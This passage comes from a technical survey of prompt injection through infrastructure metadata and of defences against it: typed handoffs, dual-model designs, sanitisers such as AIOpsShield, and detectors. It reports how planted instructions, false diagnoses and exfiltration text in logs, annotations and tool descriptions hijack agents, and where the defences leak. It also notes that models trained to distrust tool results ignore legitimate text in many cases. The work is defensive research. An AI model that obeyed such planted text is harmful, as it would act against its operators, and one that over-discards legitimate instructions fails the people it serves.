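| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 had the best result on the fixed attacks and the worst of these three against Shade. Anthropic calls the Shade test deliberately permissive, because a real attacker can't usually practise on the target. But *LogJack* is also a fixed set of texts, so an attacker who adapted to Claude Sonnet 4.6 might succeed more than 0% of the time.

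The probes in the last two columns are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. They prevented nearly four-fifths of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1, much better than any detector did on logs. The comparison isn't direct, because these attacks took place in coding environments, and Anthropic doesn't report how the probes handle a false diagnosis in a log entry.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. The card also discloses a weakness, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains. Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts. Digital Matters looked for a figure for how much more likely, but didn't find one.

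This weakness could matter for metadata because the harness determines where a field appears. A manifest that the agent fetches arrives as a tool result, which marks the text as coming from elsewhere. An engineer who pastes the same manifest into a chat removes that signal. The GitHub workflows that insert an issue's title directly into a prompt do much the same thing. However, Anthropic's finding concerns users who paste text, so applying it to automated workflows is a guess.

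TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures for a somewhat older model family. Indirect attacks, through channels that include code repositories and tool responses, had average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% against the three GPT-5.6 models. These averages don't separate repositories from emails or web pages. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time against one of the three models.

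These numbers all predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and rates can fall quickly from one release to the next. On one test without safeguards, Anthropic measured a drop from 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. The newest models may well resist planted commands better than any model in *LogJack*.

A system card's figure, however, does not measure the risk from a particular field. Claude Opus 4.6 had different results in tests that used different attacks and tools. VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in Anthropic's constrained coding test, but that attackers who had 200 attempts against it in a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards. In Harsh Shah's *LogJack*, it ran the planted command in 8.8% of trials.

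The system cards also measure how often a model follows an injected instruction, which leaves out much of what a misleading field can do. For example, an agent may believe a false diagnosis, or approve a commit because its author field contains a famous name, without following any instruction. The number of attempts matters too, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make a real attacker easier to detect. This helps more with an annotation, which few people can edit, than with a web server's log, where thousands of failed requests a day may be normal.

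## What a typed schema does and does not constrain

A schema check tests whether a value has the right type and gives the same answer every time, whereas detectors and better-trained models have to judge what text means and sometimes get it wrong. How much a schema helps against prompt injection depends on where a developer applies it. A schema can check a record before the model reads it, force the model's output into a fixed format, or limit what one model may pass to another. Only the last of these keeps planted text away from the model that chooses actions.

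### Checking a record before the model reads it

A Kubernetes annotation passes validation whatever its text says, and the model then reads every word of it.

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tests what an attacker can do with a single string in an otherwise numeric record. A conventional control program tracked electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation, while a language model explained each step to the operator. Each demand reading included a text field naming its source, which was the only thing the attacker controlled.

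The researchers tried five standard kinds of injection on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini, and seven of the 15 combinations worked. One kind worked on all three models, making them reveal information from elsewhere in their prompts, such as assumptions about the grid's capacity. Of the other four kinds, none worked on GPT-4o, one worked on Claude 3 Opus, and three worked on Gemini.

These results are rough. The paper's summary describes one trial per combination, but the caption of its results table refers to a majority of attempts, and one chart doesn't match that table. At least two of the models are old. The experiment is reasonable evidence that one string field can be enough for an attack, but the results can't be used to rank the models. Raval and colleagues suggest replacing the field with an enum or limiting its length, though they didn't test either.

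The kind of text a field accepts may also affect how often an attack works. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied the definitions that MCP servers provide for their tools. The attacker ran a server that the user had connected, and tried to make the agent finish the real task and then send that server a copy of the user's request and the results. The researchers placed a short piece of text in a tool's name, a parameter's name, a parameter's default value or the tool's description. They compared the four placements on 160 GitHub tasks with GPT-4o.

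Of the four fields, attacks placed in the description succeeded most often. The description accepts ordinary prose, while the other three fields have to follow the tighter syntax of program code. But the description is also where models normally get directions for using a tool, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from syntax. In later tests with longer text in the description, the attack succeeded in at least 62% of runs for each of 18 combinations of model and server.

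A schema may also accept fields that its author never considered. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) found in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* that every schema in a sample of 5,778 deployed tools accepted undeclared fields.

### Forcing the model's answer into a format

Many model providers let developers require a model's answer to fit a schema. A company might allow its log-reading model to answer only `benign`, `suspicious` or `malicious`. The answer then cannot contain a phishing link or a stolen password. But the model still reads the whole log entry before it picks a label, so text planted in the entry can influence the choice.

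Pandey and Bhujang tested this on GPT-4o-mini with several defences. False claims of approval had succeeded in 68% of cases. The rate fell to 15% when the researchers put tags around each field and told the model not to treat the contents as instructions, but rose to 33% when they kept the tags and also restricted the answer to fixed labels.

That increase is too large to be noise, because each condition had 120 malicious entries and a margin of error of seven to nine percentage points. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a choice between two labels makes doubtful cases more likely to be labelled "harmless". This explanation is hard to assess, because their description of the experiment lists three labels. Fixed formats did help with summaries. Tags cut the success rate of the most effective attack on them from 96% to 75%, and adding a template cut it to 38%, which is still too high for an operator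 to rely on the summaries.

Newer models do better, at least against crude attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test in which researchers added instruction-like text to commit titles, command lines and other fields in generated security logs. Even when every field an attacker could write to contained such text, Gemini 4 closed no case because of it. A smaller model wrongly closed one case and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed.

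The paper calls this a weak test, which seems right, since even GPT-4o-mini resisted open commands when classifying entries. The newer result is still useful because few tests have planted text in commit titles.

Tool calls have the same weakness, which is why Docker's gateway accepted correctly formed calls that the user had never asked for.

### One log record under three schemas

A harmless record shows what a stricter type removes. Suppose a shop's checkout service logs this:

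```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T14:02:11Z",
  "service": "checkout",
  "status": 503,
  "message": "Payment provider timed out after 30 s; order kept in queue"
}
```

A developer could define the `message` field that reaches the agent in any of these ways:

```yaml
# Open string
message: { type: string }

# Short restricted string, with the rules for a Kubernetes label value
message:
  type: string
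  maxLength: 63
  pattern: "^[A-Za-z0-9]([A-Za-z0-9._-]*[A-Za-z0-9])?$"

# Enum
message:
  enum: [timeout, refused, out_of_memory, disk_full,
         bad_request, login_failed, bad_config, unknown]
```

The open string leaves the message unchanged. Under the restricted string, a program would have to shorten it to something like `payment-provider-timeout-30s`. Under the enum, it becomes `timeout`. The agent still learns what kind of fault occurred, but not that the payment provider caused it or that the order is safe in a queue.

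Counting the possible values gives a limit on how much information each version can carry. A field with $N$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so an enum with eight values carries 3. A label value of 63 characters has 62 options at each end (upper- and lower-case letters and digits) and 65 in between, where dashes, underscores and dots are also allowed:

$$2\log_2 62 + 61\log_2 65 \approx 379 \text{ bits}$$

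Shorter label values add less than a tenth of a bit to this total. The figures in this table are simple arithmetic from the limits of each type, not published measurements:

| What the agent may receive | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| True or false | 1 bit |
| One of eight fixed values | 3 bits |
| Two whole-number scores from 0 to 10 | 6.9 bits |
| A Kubernetes label value | About 380 bits |
| 256 KiB of Kubernetes annotations | About 2.1 million bits |
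| A log attribute with no length limit | No upper limit |

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that ranks types by how much information they can hold, with true-or-false values below enums and enums below strings. When an isolated model reads untrusted text and answers true or false, FIDES labels the answer untrusted and records its type. The operator's policy can then let that one-bit answer influence an important action while blocking a free-text answer from the same source.

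*L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public bug reports. A separate model reads each report and returns one of three fixed words, so the report's author can influence the agent by at most $\log_2 3$ (about 1.6) bits per call, assuming the call's timing and failures reveal nothing more. The paper warns that this protection fails if the sorting agent fetches the page itself. Operations agents could easily have the same problem, since they can receive cloud tags without requesting them.

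A field's capacity in bits measures how many different messages it can carry, but not how harmful the worst one is. A single bit could do enormous damage if it indicates whether a database is unused. Conversely, almost all possible 63-character label values are gibberish that no model would act on.

The calculation is more useful for spotting fields that accept far more data than they need. A field that records the severity of a fault does not need 256 KiB. Repeated answers also add up, so an agent that asks a hundred times for one of three words could receive almost 160 bits in total.

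### From two models to typed answers

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a privileged model that chooses actions and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes messages between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
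2. The controller stores the text under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the actual text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model never reads the email or the summary. An instruction in the email could still corrupt the summary, but it couldn't directly make the privileged model delete the user's inbox.

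Replacing text with a variable works well if the agent only has to move the text around, but it fails if the agent's next step depends on what the text says, as it does in most operations work. For example, an agent can't diagnose a fault from a log entry that it sees only as `$VAR1`.

Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories and software checks the answer before passing it on. Willison still called the whole pattern "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one coding mistake could let untrusted text through.

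*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) develops the exception further. In one of its examples, an agent must find a month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is included in the email, a result its author could also have achieved by supplying a real invoice.

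Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would allow some short strings in a coding agent's schema. The quarantined model would convert outside documentation into a strict description of the available functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. They think this format is unlikely to let an injection through, but they don't rule it out.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) removes that remaining opening. The quarantined model may send the privileged model only integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and enums whose options the developer wrote in advance, or lists and objects made from these. Free text can still travel in a variable that the privileged model can't read, as in Willison's design. Jacob and colleagues call the typed message between the two models a handoff.

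### Fixing a bug without reading the report

Their most demanding example is an agent that repairs software from public GitHub issues. The agent that makes the repair never sees the issue:

1. A quarantined agent reads the issue and explores a copy of the code.
2. It fills in the handoff, which contains the type of bug (one of 52), the likely size of the fix (one of three) and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each place consists of a file number, a first line, a last line and one of eight roles, such as "may contain the bug".
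3. Ordinary software replaces each file number with the file's path.
4. A planner receives the handoff and a clean copy of the code, and writes three possible repair plans in plain English.
5. A quarantined judge compares the plans with the original issue and returns only the number of the best one.
6. The privileged agent receives the handoff and the winning plan, and writes the repair in another clean copy.

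The judge reads the whole issue but can return only a choice among three plans, which a planner wrote without access to the issue. This lets the system use all the details in the issue without exposing the privileged agent to it.

The quarantined agent in this example can run commands, unlike Willison's quarantined model, which had no tools. An injected instruction could therefore still make the agent misuse its own copy of the code. This does little harm in an isolated container, where the researchers ran their tests, but could do more if the container had passwords or network access.

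The handoff also shows why capacity is a poor measure of risk. In a project with 2,000 files of up to 1,000 lines each, every suspicious location carries about 34 bits, so a list of eleven carries about as much as a Kubernetes label value. But a label can contain a readable phrase, while the handoff gives the privileged agent file paths and line numbers. Jacob and colleagues still recommend short lists, to prevent anyone from encoding a message in the numbers.

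### What the separation costs

Jacob and colleagues also built a shopping agent and a calendar agent. The shopping agent has to judge products partly by their reviews. A quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. The calendar agent arranges meetings by email, and its quarantined model turns each reply into a list of time slots.

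The researchers tested each agent with and without the typed handoff:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without handoff | Tasks completed with handoff | Attack success without handoff | Attack success with handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

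An attack succeeded if it made the shopping agent reject a product it would otherwise have bought, made the calendar agent reveal private details of the user's appointments, or made the bug fixer add an unrelated file to its repair.

The handoff had no measurable effect on the performance of the shopping and calendar agents. This is more impressive for the calendar agent, because the shopping agent failed at nearly four-fifths of its tasks anyway. The bug fixer solved 81 of 180 problems instead of 123, a loss of about a third. Jacob and colleagues explain that descriptions in ordinary language play a key role in repairing real bugs.

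An agent that diagnoses outages is probably more like the bug fixer than the calendar agent. A list of slots can hold everything important about a meeting time, but it may leave out the one unexpected detail in an error message that explains a fault. Jacob and colleagues also found that designing a good handoff for the bug fixer took considerable trial and error.

The zeros in the last column aren't convincing on their own, because the researchers tried only one attack text per agent. A better argument is that the text can't reach the privileged agent, but this holds only if the software enforces the types and nothing else brings in outside text. For example, file paths in the bug fixer's handoff come from the project's own code, so they are only as trustworthy as the people who can add files to it.

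The calendar agent still copies the meeting's description into the user's calendar, through a variable whose contents it can't read. Another agent that later reads the calendar without the same protection will read whatever the sender wrote.

### A valid value can still be false

Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead an agent with false information, which they consider arguably distinct from prompt injection. That is a reasonable limit for a security guarantee, since no type can establish that a statement is true. But false diagnoses in telemetry fooled operations agents about 90% of the time, and such attacks can take down a service whether or not they count as prompt injection.

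*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) examines what an attacker could still do through typed answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played an attacker who could change any answer from the quarantined model to any other valid value while an agent worked on GitLab. Changing one true-or-false answer was enough to make the agent invite a new member to the wrong project. Some other attacks would be much harder in practice, because the attacker would have to guess the user's task and the agent's search terms beforehand. The test shows what could go wrong in the worst case, but not how often a real attacker would succeed.

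A false answer could also reveal a secret. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) models agents mathematically and assumes that an injection into the quarantined model can only corrupt its answer. But the attacker chooses how to corrupt it, and the answer may depend on anything in the query. If a developer sends the quarantined model a log entry along with a customer's details, even a valid enum value could reveal something about the customer. The safest query therefore contains only the text that the model has to interpret.

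In incident diagnosis, a typed handoff would probably stop only some of the attacks that Pasquini and colleagues tested. One of their planted diagnoses recommended software from an untrusted source. An enum value such as `bad_config` can't carry the name of that source, so the privileged model would have to produce the name independently. Another planted diagnosis recommended returning to an older version with known flaws. If the quarantined model accepted that diagnosis and reported a faulty release, the privileged model might well choose the same remedy independently, because rolling back is a normal response to a faulty release. There seems to be no published test of this.

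In a separate experiment on the electricity grid, Raval and colleagues tested false numbers by shifting each demand reading by 600 megawatts for ten steps. Every false reading was still a valid number, but the shift moved the control program's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. The three language models wrote 30 explanations during this period, none of which mentioned a problem.

This leaves open whether language models can notice false data. The shift was only about one and a half times the program's usual error, and each explanation covered a single step. The prompt also told the models to focus on practical implications, not the mathematics. A person with the same instructions might have missed the shift too.

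Combining many sources can limit the effect of false values. The shopping agent uses the median score, so one dishonest review among twenty barely changes the result. This works less well for logs, because a single outsider can generate most of the entries by sending thousands of requests.

It also helps to give the quarantined model a way to report that the text doesn't contain an answer. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent whose quarantined model must do this whenever the schema has a value for failure. The `unknown` option in the log example likewise keeps the model from having to choose a cause when the message gives no clue. But `unknown` won't help when an attacker has supplied a clear and convincing explanation.

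A developer can also separate values by who determined them. In the checkout record, the server set the status code, while a quarantined model might have inferred the cause from text a visitor typed. Both are valid under the schema, but only the status code is a direct observation. The privileged agent should treat the cause as a suggestion and check it against measurements that visitors can't write to. For example, if the handoff contains `out_of_memory`, the agent can look at the machine's memory use before restarting anything.

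## Sanitising fields while keeping their meaning

The annotation on the checkout service reads "Payments team owns this. Ask them before resizing." If an operator deletes every annotation before the agent reads a manifest, planted text can't reach the agent through annotations, but the agent also loses this warning and may resize the service without asking.

Sanitisation means removing or replacing untrusted text before the agent reads the record. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) sets it two goals: neutralise any planted instructions, and keep as much as possible of the harmless text that the task needs. Developers have four main ways to attempt this. Here is what each would do to the payments note, as an illustration and not a test result:

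| Approach | What the agent receives | What it loses | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the field | Nothing | The owner and the warning | Nothing through this field |
| Strip hidden characters and markup | The whole note | Only text that a person wouldn't see | Anything a visible sentence can do |
| Replace the value with a placeholder | `Note#1` | The wording, but not whether two records share a note | Nothing through its wording |
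| Have a model extract the required data | `owner: payments`, `ask_before: resize` | Whatever the model leaves out | Lead the model to extract a false value |

Tools often return fields that an agent doesn't need, and dropping them doesn't affect its task. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs one email address but calls a tool that also returns a phone number, a postal address, a description and comments. Similarly, an agent that checks how many copies of a service are running doesn't need the service's annotations. Choosing which fields to drop is harder in incident diagnosis, because nobody knows in advance which field will help identify the cause.

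### What the filters for repository text remove

GitHub and Anthropic both strip hidden text before their coding agents read an issue or a pull request. According to GitHub's documentation for Copilot cloud agent, hidden characters and the contents of HTML comments don't reach the model. Guan's attack on Copilot relied on an HTML comment, so this filter addresses it. GitHub also filters by author, so the agent never receives comments from users without write access.

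The filter in Claude Code Action covers more kinds of markup. It removes HTML comments, invisible characters, the alternative text of images, hidden HTML attributes and HTML entities (codes that stand for characters). Anthropic warns that new ways to bypass it may appear and recommends that maintainers review the raw text from outside contributors before Claude processes it. Some other filters also normalise Unicode, for example by converting full-width letters to ordinary ones and removing characters that reverse the direction of text.

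Most issues keep their meaning after passing through these filters, but an agent might miss a screenshot's description or fail to find a bug caused by an invisible character in a configuration file.

They also leave every visible sentence in place, including titles like those Guan and Khan used. GitHub says that whoever starts an agent should clearly see all the information guiding it, and hidden text prevents that. The filter therefore limits the model's input to what the maintainer can see, but the maintainer still has to notice any problem. GitHub's rule about write access concerns comments, so an outsider's issue can presumably still reach Copilot if a maintainer assigns it.

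*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that filters for suspicious phrases fail because no list of patterns can cover the endless ways to phrase a request. In the same tests, a check that searched the model's output for known secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks, because the list of secrets was finite. Removing hidden characters works fairly well because they are closer to the finite case.

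### How AIOpsShield replaces outsiders' text

AIOpsShield replaces any value that an outsider could have supplied, without judging its wording, so it replaces ordinary user names as well as attacks. Pasquini and colleagues designed it for operations agents. They assumed that developers can list the kinds of telemetry an application will produce before it is deployed, that software can split those records into parts, and that text from outsiders seldom helps to find a fault.

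The setup takes place before the agent goes into service:

1. A crawler lists the places where the application accepts input. Developers can add any that it missed.
2. A fuzzer, a program that sends malformed requests, puts a unique marker string into those inputs.
3. AIOpsShield collects the application's logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including copies that the application has re-encoded. Wherever the marker turns up, an outsider could have put text.
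4. It derives a template for each affected kind of record, which identifies the parts that outsiders can fill.

Ordinary software derives the template for JSON records. For less structured log lines, a language model writes a regular expression (a pattern that splits the line into parts) and names each part.

Real input may contain characters that the marker lacks, so AIOpsShield swaps the marker for five random strings drawn from all printable characters and asks the model for one expression that fits all five lines. Software tests the expression and returns any errors to the model until it works. Pasquini and colleagues recommend a manual check as well, because an expression that passes these tests may not fit every future input. An attacker can't influence the model at this stage, since all the requests come from the defender.

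One of their examples is an error from the social network, which appears when someone tries to unfollow a user who doesn't exist. In shortened form, the setup produces this line:

```
[2025-Jun-01 08:51:02] <warning>: errorCode=SE_THRIFT_HANDLER_ERROR, message=User: CANARY is not registered
```

The template splits it into a timestamp, an error code and a user name. Only the user name contains the marker, `CANARY`, so AIOpsShield labels that part untrusted.

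Suppose a visitor later causes the same error with the name `maria.k`. When the agent asks for the logs, AIOpsShield intercepts the reply, matches the line to its template, and replaces the name:

```
Stored: [2025-Jun-02 14:17:29] <warning>: errorCode=SE_THRIFT_HANDLER_ERROR, message=User: maria.k is not registered
Agent:  [2025-Jun-02 14:17:29] <warning>: errorCode=SE_THRIFT_HANDLER_ERROR, message=User: User#12 is not registered
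```

The agent can still see when the error happened, what kind it was and that it concerned an unregistered user. The name `maria.k` becomes `User#12` in every entry where it appears, even in later sessions, and a different name gets a different number. AIOpsShield treats the output of the agent's shell commands the same way.

Consistent placeholders let the agent distinguish fifty failed logins for one user from one failed login for each of fifty users, and repeated requests for one missing page from requests for hundreds of different missing pages. A filter that wrote "removed" in every entry would erase these differences.

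If the cause is an outdated link, though, the agent can't tell the engineer which one. The engineer has to look that up in the stored logs, which AIOpsShield leaves unchanged.

### What the AIOpsShield tests leave open

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel booking site and 132 for the online shop. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attacks that had succeeded in about 90% of trials, none worked.

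That result is good evidence that the templates matched and the replacement worked, but weak evidence that the list of vulnerable fields was complete. AIOpsShield finds those fields with the same crawler and fuzzer that the attack uses, so the attack was likely to reach only fields that the defence had already listed. Rewording the text would not help an adaptive attacker, because the defence does not depend on the wording, but the attacker could look for a field that the setup had missed.

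Pasquini and colleagues think such a field is unlikely to exist after a thorough setup, because defenders know their own source code and attackers usually don't. This is reasonable on the day of deployment, but most applications change often. A new release can add an error message that no template covers, so a team would have to repeat the setup regularly.

Some records may also have no structure that a template can capture, as the paper acknowledges. AIOpsShield sanitises only records that match a template, so the others would reach the agent unaltered. An operator could withhold unmatched records instead, but during an outage the agent often needs to see new kinds of error.

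To test whether AIOpsShield impairs an agent's normal work, Pasquini and colleagues ran the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 on 12 benchmark tasks, three times each, without any attack. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. They correctly call the difference statistically insignificant, but a test this small could easily miss a real loss. The agent failed every run of five tasks with or without AIOpsShield, so only the 21 runs of the other seven tasks could have revealed any harm. The benchmark's faults also occur only in the social network and the hotel site, so the test didn't cover the online shop and its 132 templates.

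The choice of faults matters more than the number of runs. All 12 tasks involved either a missing database user or a wrong port number in a Kubernetes configuration, and neither fault is related to what a visitor types. The test therefore supports the claim that outsiders' text is dispensable, but only for faults unrelated to that text.

If a search page crashes whenever a surname contains an apostrophe, an agent given placeholders could see that `User#12` fails every time and `User#13` never does, but it could not see the apostrophe that causes the crash. Ordinary software could add a few facts about each hidden value, such as its length, whether it contains punctuation, or whether it is a valid date. These facts would carry very little planted text and might be enough for the agent to find the cause, though nobody seems to have tested this.

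### Extracting only what the task needs

Yu and colleagues instead have a model read the tool's result and pass on only the necessary data. When the agent decides to call a tool, their ParseData module prompts the model to specify the data it expects, the format, and any limits on the values, such as an age between 0 and 120. Once the tool has run, the model extracts the data that fits this description and discards the rest.

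The model writes the description before it sees the result, so the result can't influence the description. But a model also extracts the data and checks its format, whereas in Jacob and colleagues' typed handoff, software enforces the types. Planted text could therefore cause ParseData to return something that breaks its own rules.

Sometimes the data the agent needs is free text, such as an email the user wants summarised. ParseData might then pass on the planted text too, so Yu and colleagues added a second module, CheckTool, which shows the text to the model and checks whether the model requests a tool call. If the model requests one, CheckTool either rejects the text or has the model delete the parts that prompted the request. Otherwise, the agent receives the full text.

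They tested both modules together on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks. The last two columns give results for the strongest of three fixed attacks:

| Model | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, both modules | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
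| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

Yu and colleagues are generous in describing their method's utility under attack as competitive. The method cut the number of tasks Qwen3 32B completed by nearly half when nobody was attacking. Under attack, the model completed 47.4% of tasks with the method and 66.0% with no defence. Operators would have fewer tasks completed every day, while attacks may be rare.

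Much of the loss came from CheckTool. On its own, it cut Qwen3 32B's task completion to 42.3%, because the model often mistook normal data for something that triggers a tool and removed it. With ParseData alone, task completion was 63.9%, or 72.2% if the model could also read the whole conversation. However, the extra context reduced Llama's task completion from 38.1% to 25.8%.

Judging from its design, CheckTool would probably do worse on infrastructure records. It might delete a runbook note about restarting a stuck service, because the note could well prompt a tool call. A false diagnosis that blames the wrong component might not prompt a tool call, in which case it would reach the agent in full.

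ParseData can't catch a false value in the right format either, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a planted sentence gives the wrong email address for a doctor the user wants to pay.

Other cleaners instruct a model to edit the text. *CausalArmor* (2026) prompts the model to remove instructions and keep only facts relevant to the user's request. *VIGIL* (2026) cleans tool descriptions more strictly, deleting commands, recommendations, words such as "must" and "should", claims that something is locked or unavailable, and error messages.

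A cleaner has to suit the kind of record it edits. Those rules make sense for a tool description, which only has to explain what the tool does. In a log, they would remove the errors it is meant to record. They would also damage many commit messages, because programmers conventionally write them as commands ("Fix timeout in payment client").

Shah and Kathrotia warn that attackers can also target a model that extracts or labels untrusted text. To support using placeholders instead of rewriting, they cite two findings about long agent sessions. In one test, models that condensed an agent's history kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. In another, coding agents solved as many problems with placeholders in place of old tool results as they did with model-written summaries, at lower cost. Neither experiment involved security, and the placeholders stood for material the agent had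 already read, so the findings only indirectly support hiding a value from the start.

### Measuring what a defence throws away

Most tests of prompt injection count how often the agent obeys planted text, so a defence that deleted every field would get a perfect score. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,168 examples that also measures what the model discards.

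In one task, a model has to list the universities named in a document, and the planted text is a harmless question asking which state another university is in. If the model obeys the question, it names the state. If it ignores the question, it leaves that university off its list, and if it treats the question as ordinary data, it includes the university. Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of cases in which the model didn't obey the planted text, and fidelity as the share in which it didn't ignore it.

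None of the 48 configurations of models and defences did well on both fidelity and security. Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. After training with SecAlign, a method that teaches models to resist injections, it reached 99.3% security but its fidelity fell to 71.0%.

Hermon and colleagues also tested 252 scenarios in which the planted text arrived in a tool result. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, but they ignored the text in 47%, 27% and 33% of cases. Even if an operator sanitises nothing, a model that has learned to distrust instructions in tool results may also disregard a legitimate one, such as the request to ask the payments team.

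Further training can reduce the trade-off. Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model further, rewarding it for treating planted text as data. On editing tasks it had not trained on, the model handled the text correctly in 80.6% of cases, up from 43.2%, and obeyed it in fewer than 1%. These experiments tested models and training methods, not filters that run before the model reads a record, but measuring how often the model handles planted text correctly and how often it obeys it would suit such filters too.

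*PIArena* (2026) evaluated sanitisers, including DataFilter and PISanitizer. DataFilter reduced average utility from 74% to 63% when there was no attack, and about half of the attacks of two fixed kinds still succeeded. Against PISanitizer, those two kinds succeeded 11% and 4% of the time, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 86% of the time. *PISmith* (2026) likewise found that none of the defences it tested both preserved utility and withstood an adaptive attacker. Yu and colleagues report near-zero attack success rates, but they tested only fixed attacks, so adaptive attacks might succeed more often.

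A sanitiser can be useful even when it isn't the main defence. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) combines a rule-based sanitiser with a check on where each action goes. If the agent wants to send data or money to a recipient the user didn't name, the recipient must normally come from a typed field in a tool's result, such as an email's sender, rather than from free text. In 2,847 attacks on AgentDojo with one standard template, no action reached an attacker's target. When there was no attack, defended agents completed 52.2% of tasks and undefended agents 54.0%. Under attack, the figures were 47.4% and 41.7%.

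Lim and colleagues tested the parts separately on only one model, where the check on recipients stopped every attack on its own. Adding the sanitiser raised the share of completed tasks by about ten percentage points in two of the four groups, because agents that never read the planted text did not propose the attacker's actions and continued with the user's task.

The sanitiser may not achieve the same result with an operations agent. Some of its rules match the benchmark's own attack template, which made the attacks easier to catch than unfamiliar text would be. Many operations, such as restarting a service, also have no recipient to check. The rules could also damage a manifest, because when a sentence addresses the agent, the sanitiser deletes everything from there to the end of the tool's result. If the annotation in the checkout manifest contained such a sentence, the sanitiser would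 delete the whole specification below it.

### When is it worth hiding a field?

Hermon and colleagues offer a simple rule for choosing between keeping a suspicious passage and removing it. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the passage is unsafe, $C_{\text{sec}}$ the cost of a hijacked agent, and $C_{\text{fid}}$ the cost of losing harmless text. Removing the passage is the better choice when

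$$\alpha > \frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}} + C_{\text{sec}}}$$

Suppose an agent can delete databases, and its operator considers a hijack 99 times as bad as a lost clue. The operator should remove any passage with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. If the agent can only write reports and the two outcomes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. An operator could therefore reasonably hide the same annotation from one agent and show it to another.

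$\alpha$ is hard to estimate. Detectors can't supply it for operational text, since those tested on logs missed nearly every injection. A field's origin is probably a better guide. An operator can treat a value from an anonymous web request as riskier than an annotation that only three engineers can edit, without reading either. The rule also assumes that the operator must keep or remove the whole passage, but placeholders and extraction let the operator keep part of it.

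### Labels, annotations and commit messages

No published study seems to compare sanitisers on container labels, Kubernetes annotations or commit messages, so the suggestions here are inferences from the tests on logs and office tasks.

Kubernetes labels are the easiest fields to sanitise because agents mostly use them to find and match objects, which still works when software replaces each value with a consistent placeholder. If a service and a container both carry `Label#3`, the agent can tell that they belong together. When the agent searches for `Label#3`, software can restore the real value before the call runs, much as Willison's controller does with variables. Values from a short approved list, such as `production` and `staging`, can stay readable because the operator wrote the list.

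Docker image labels need more care because they can hold ordinary prose. A program can check that a version label looks like a version number and pass it on, but a description is harder to sanitise. An agent that only checks for outdated images can do without the description, but an assistant like Gordon needs it to explain what an image is for, so replacing it with a placeholder would make the answer useless. In that case, a quarantined model should write the explanation, and the text should go to the user and not to the model that chooses tool calls.

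The key is a good place to start when sanitising an annotation, because many keys belong to a known program and have a predictable kind of value that software can check. Software can also replace a phone number with a placeholder and still show engineers the original number. The main difficulty is the notes that people write for each other, because their meaning depends on their wording. If `Note#1` replaces a note about resizing, the agent can't use what the note said.

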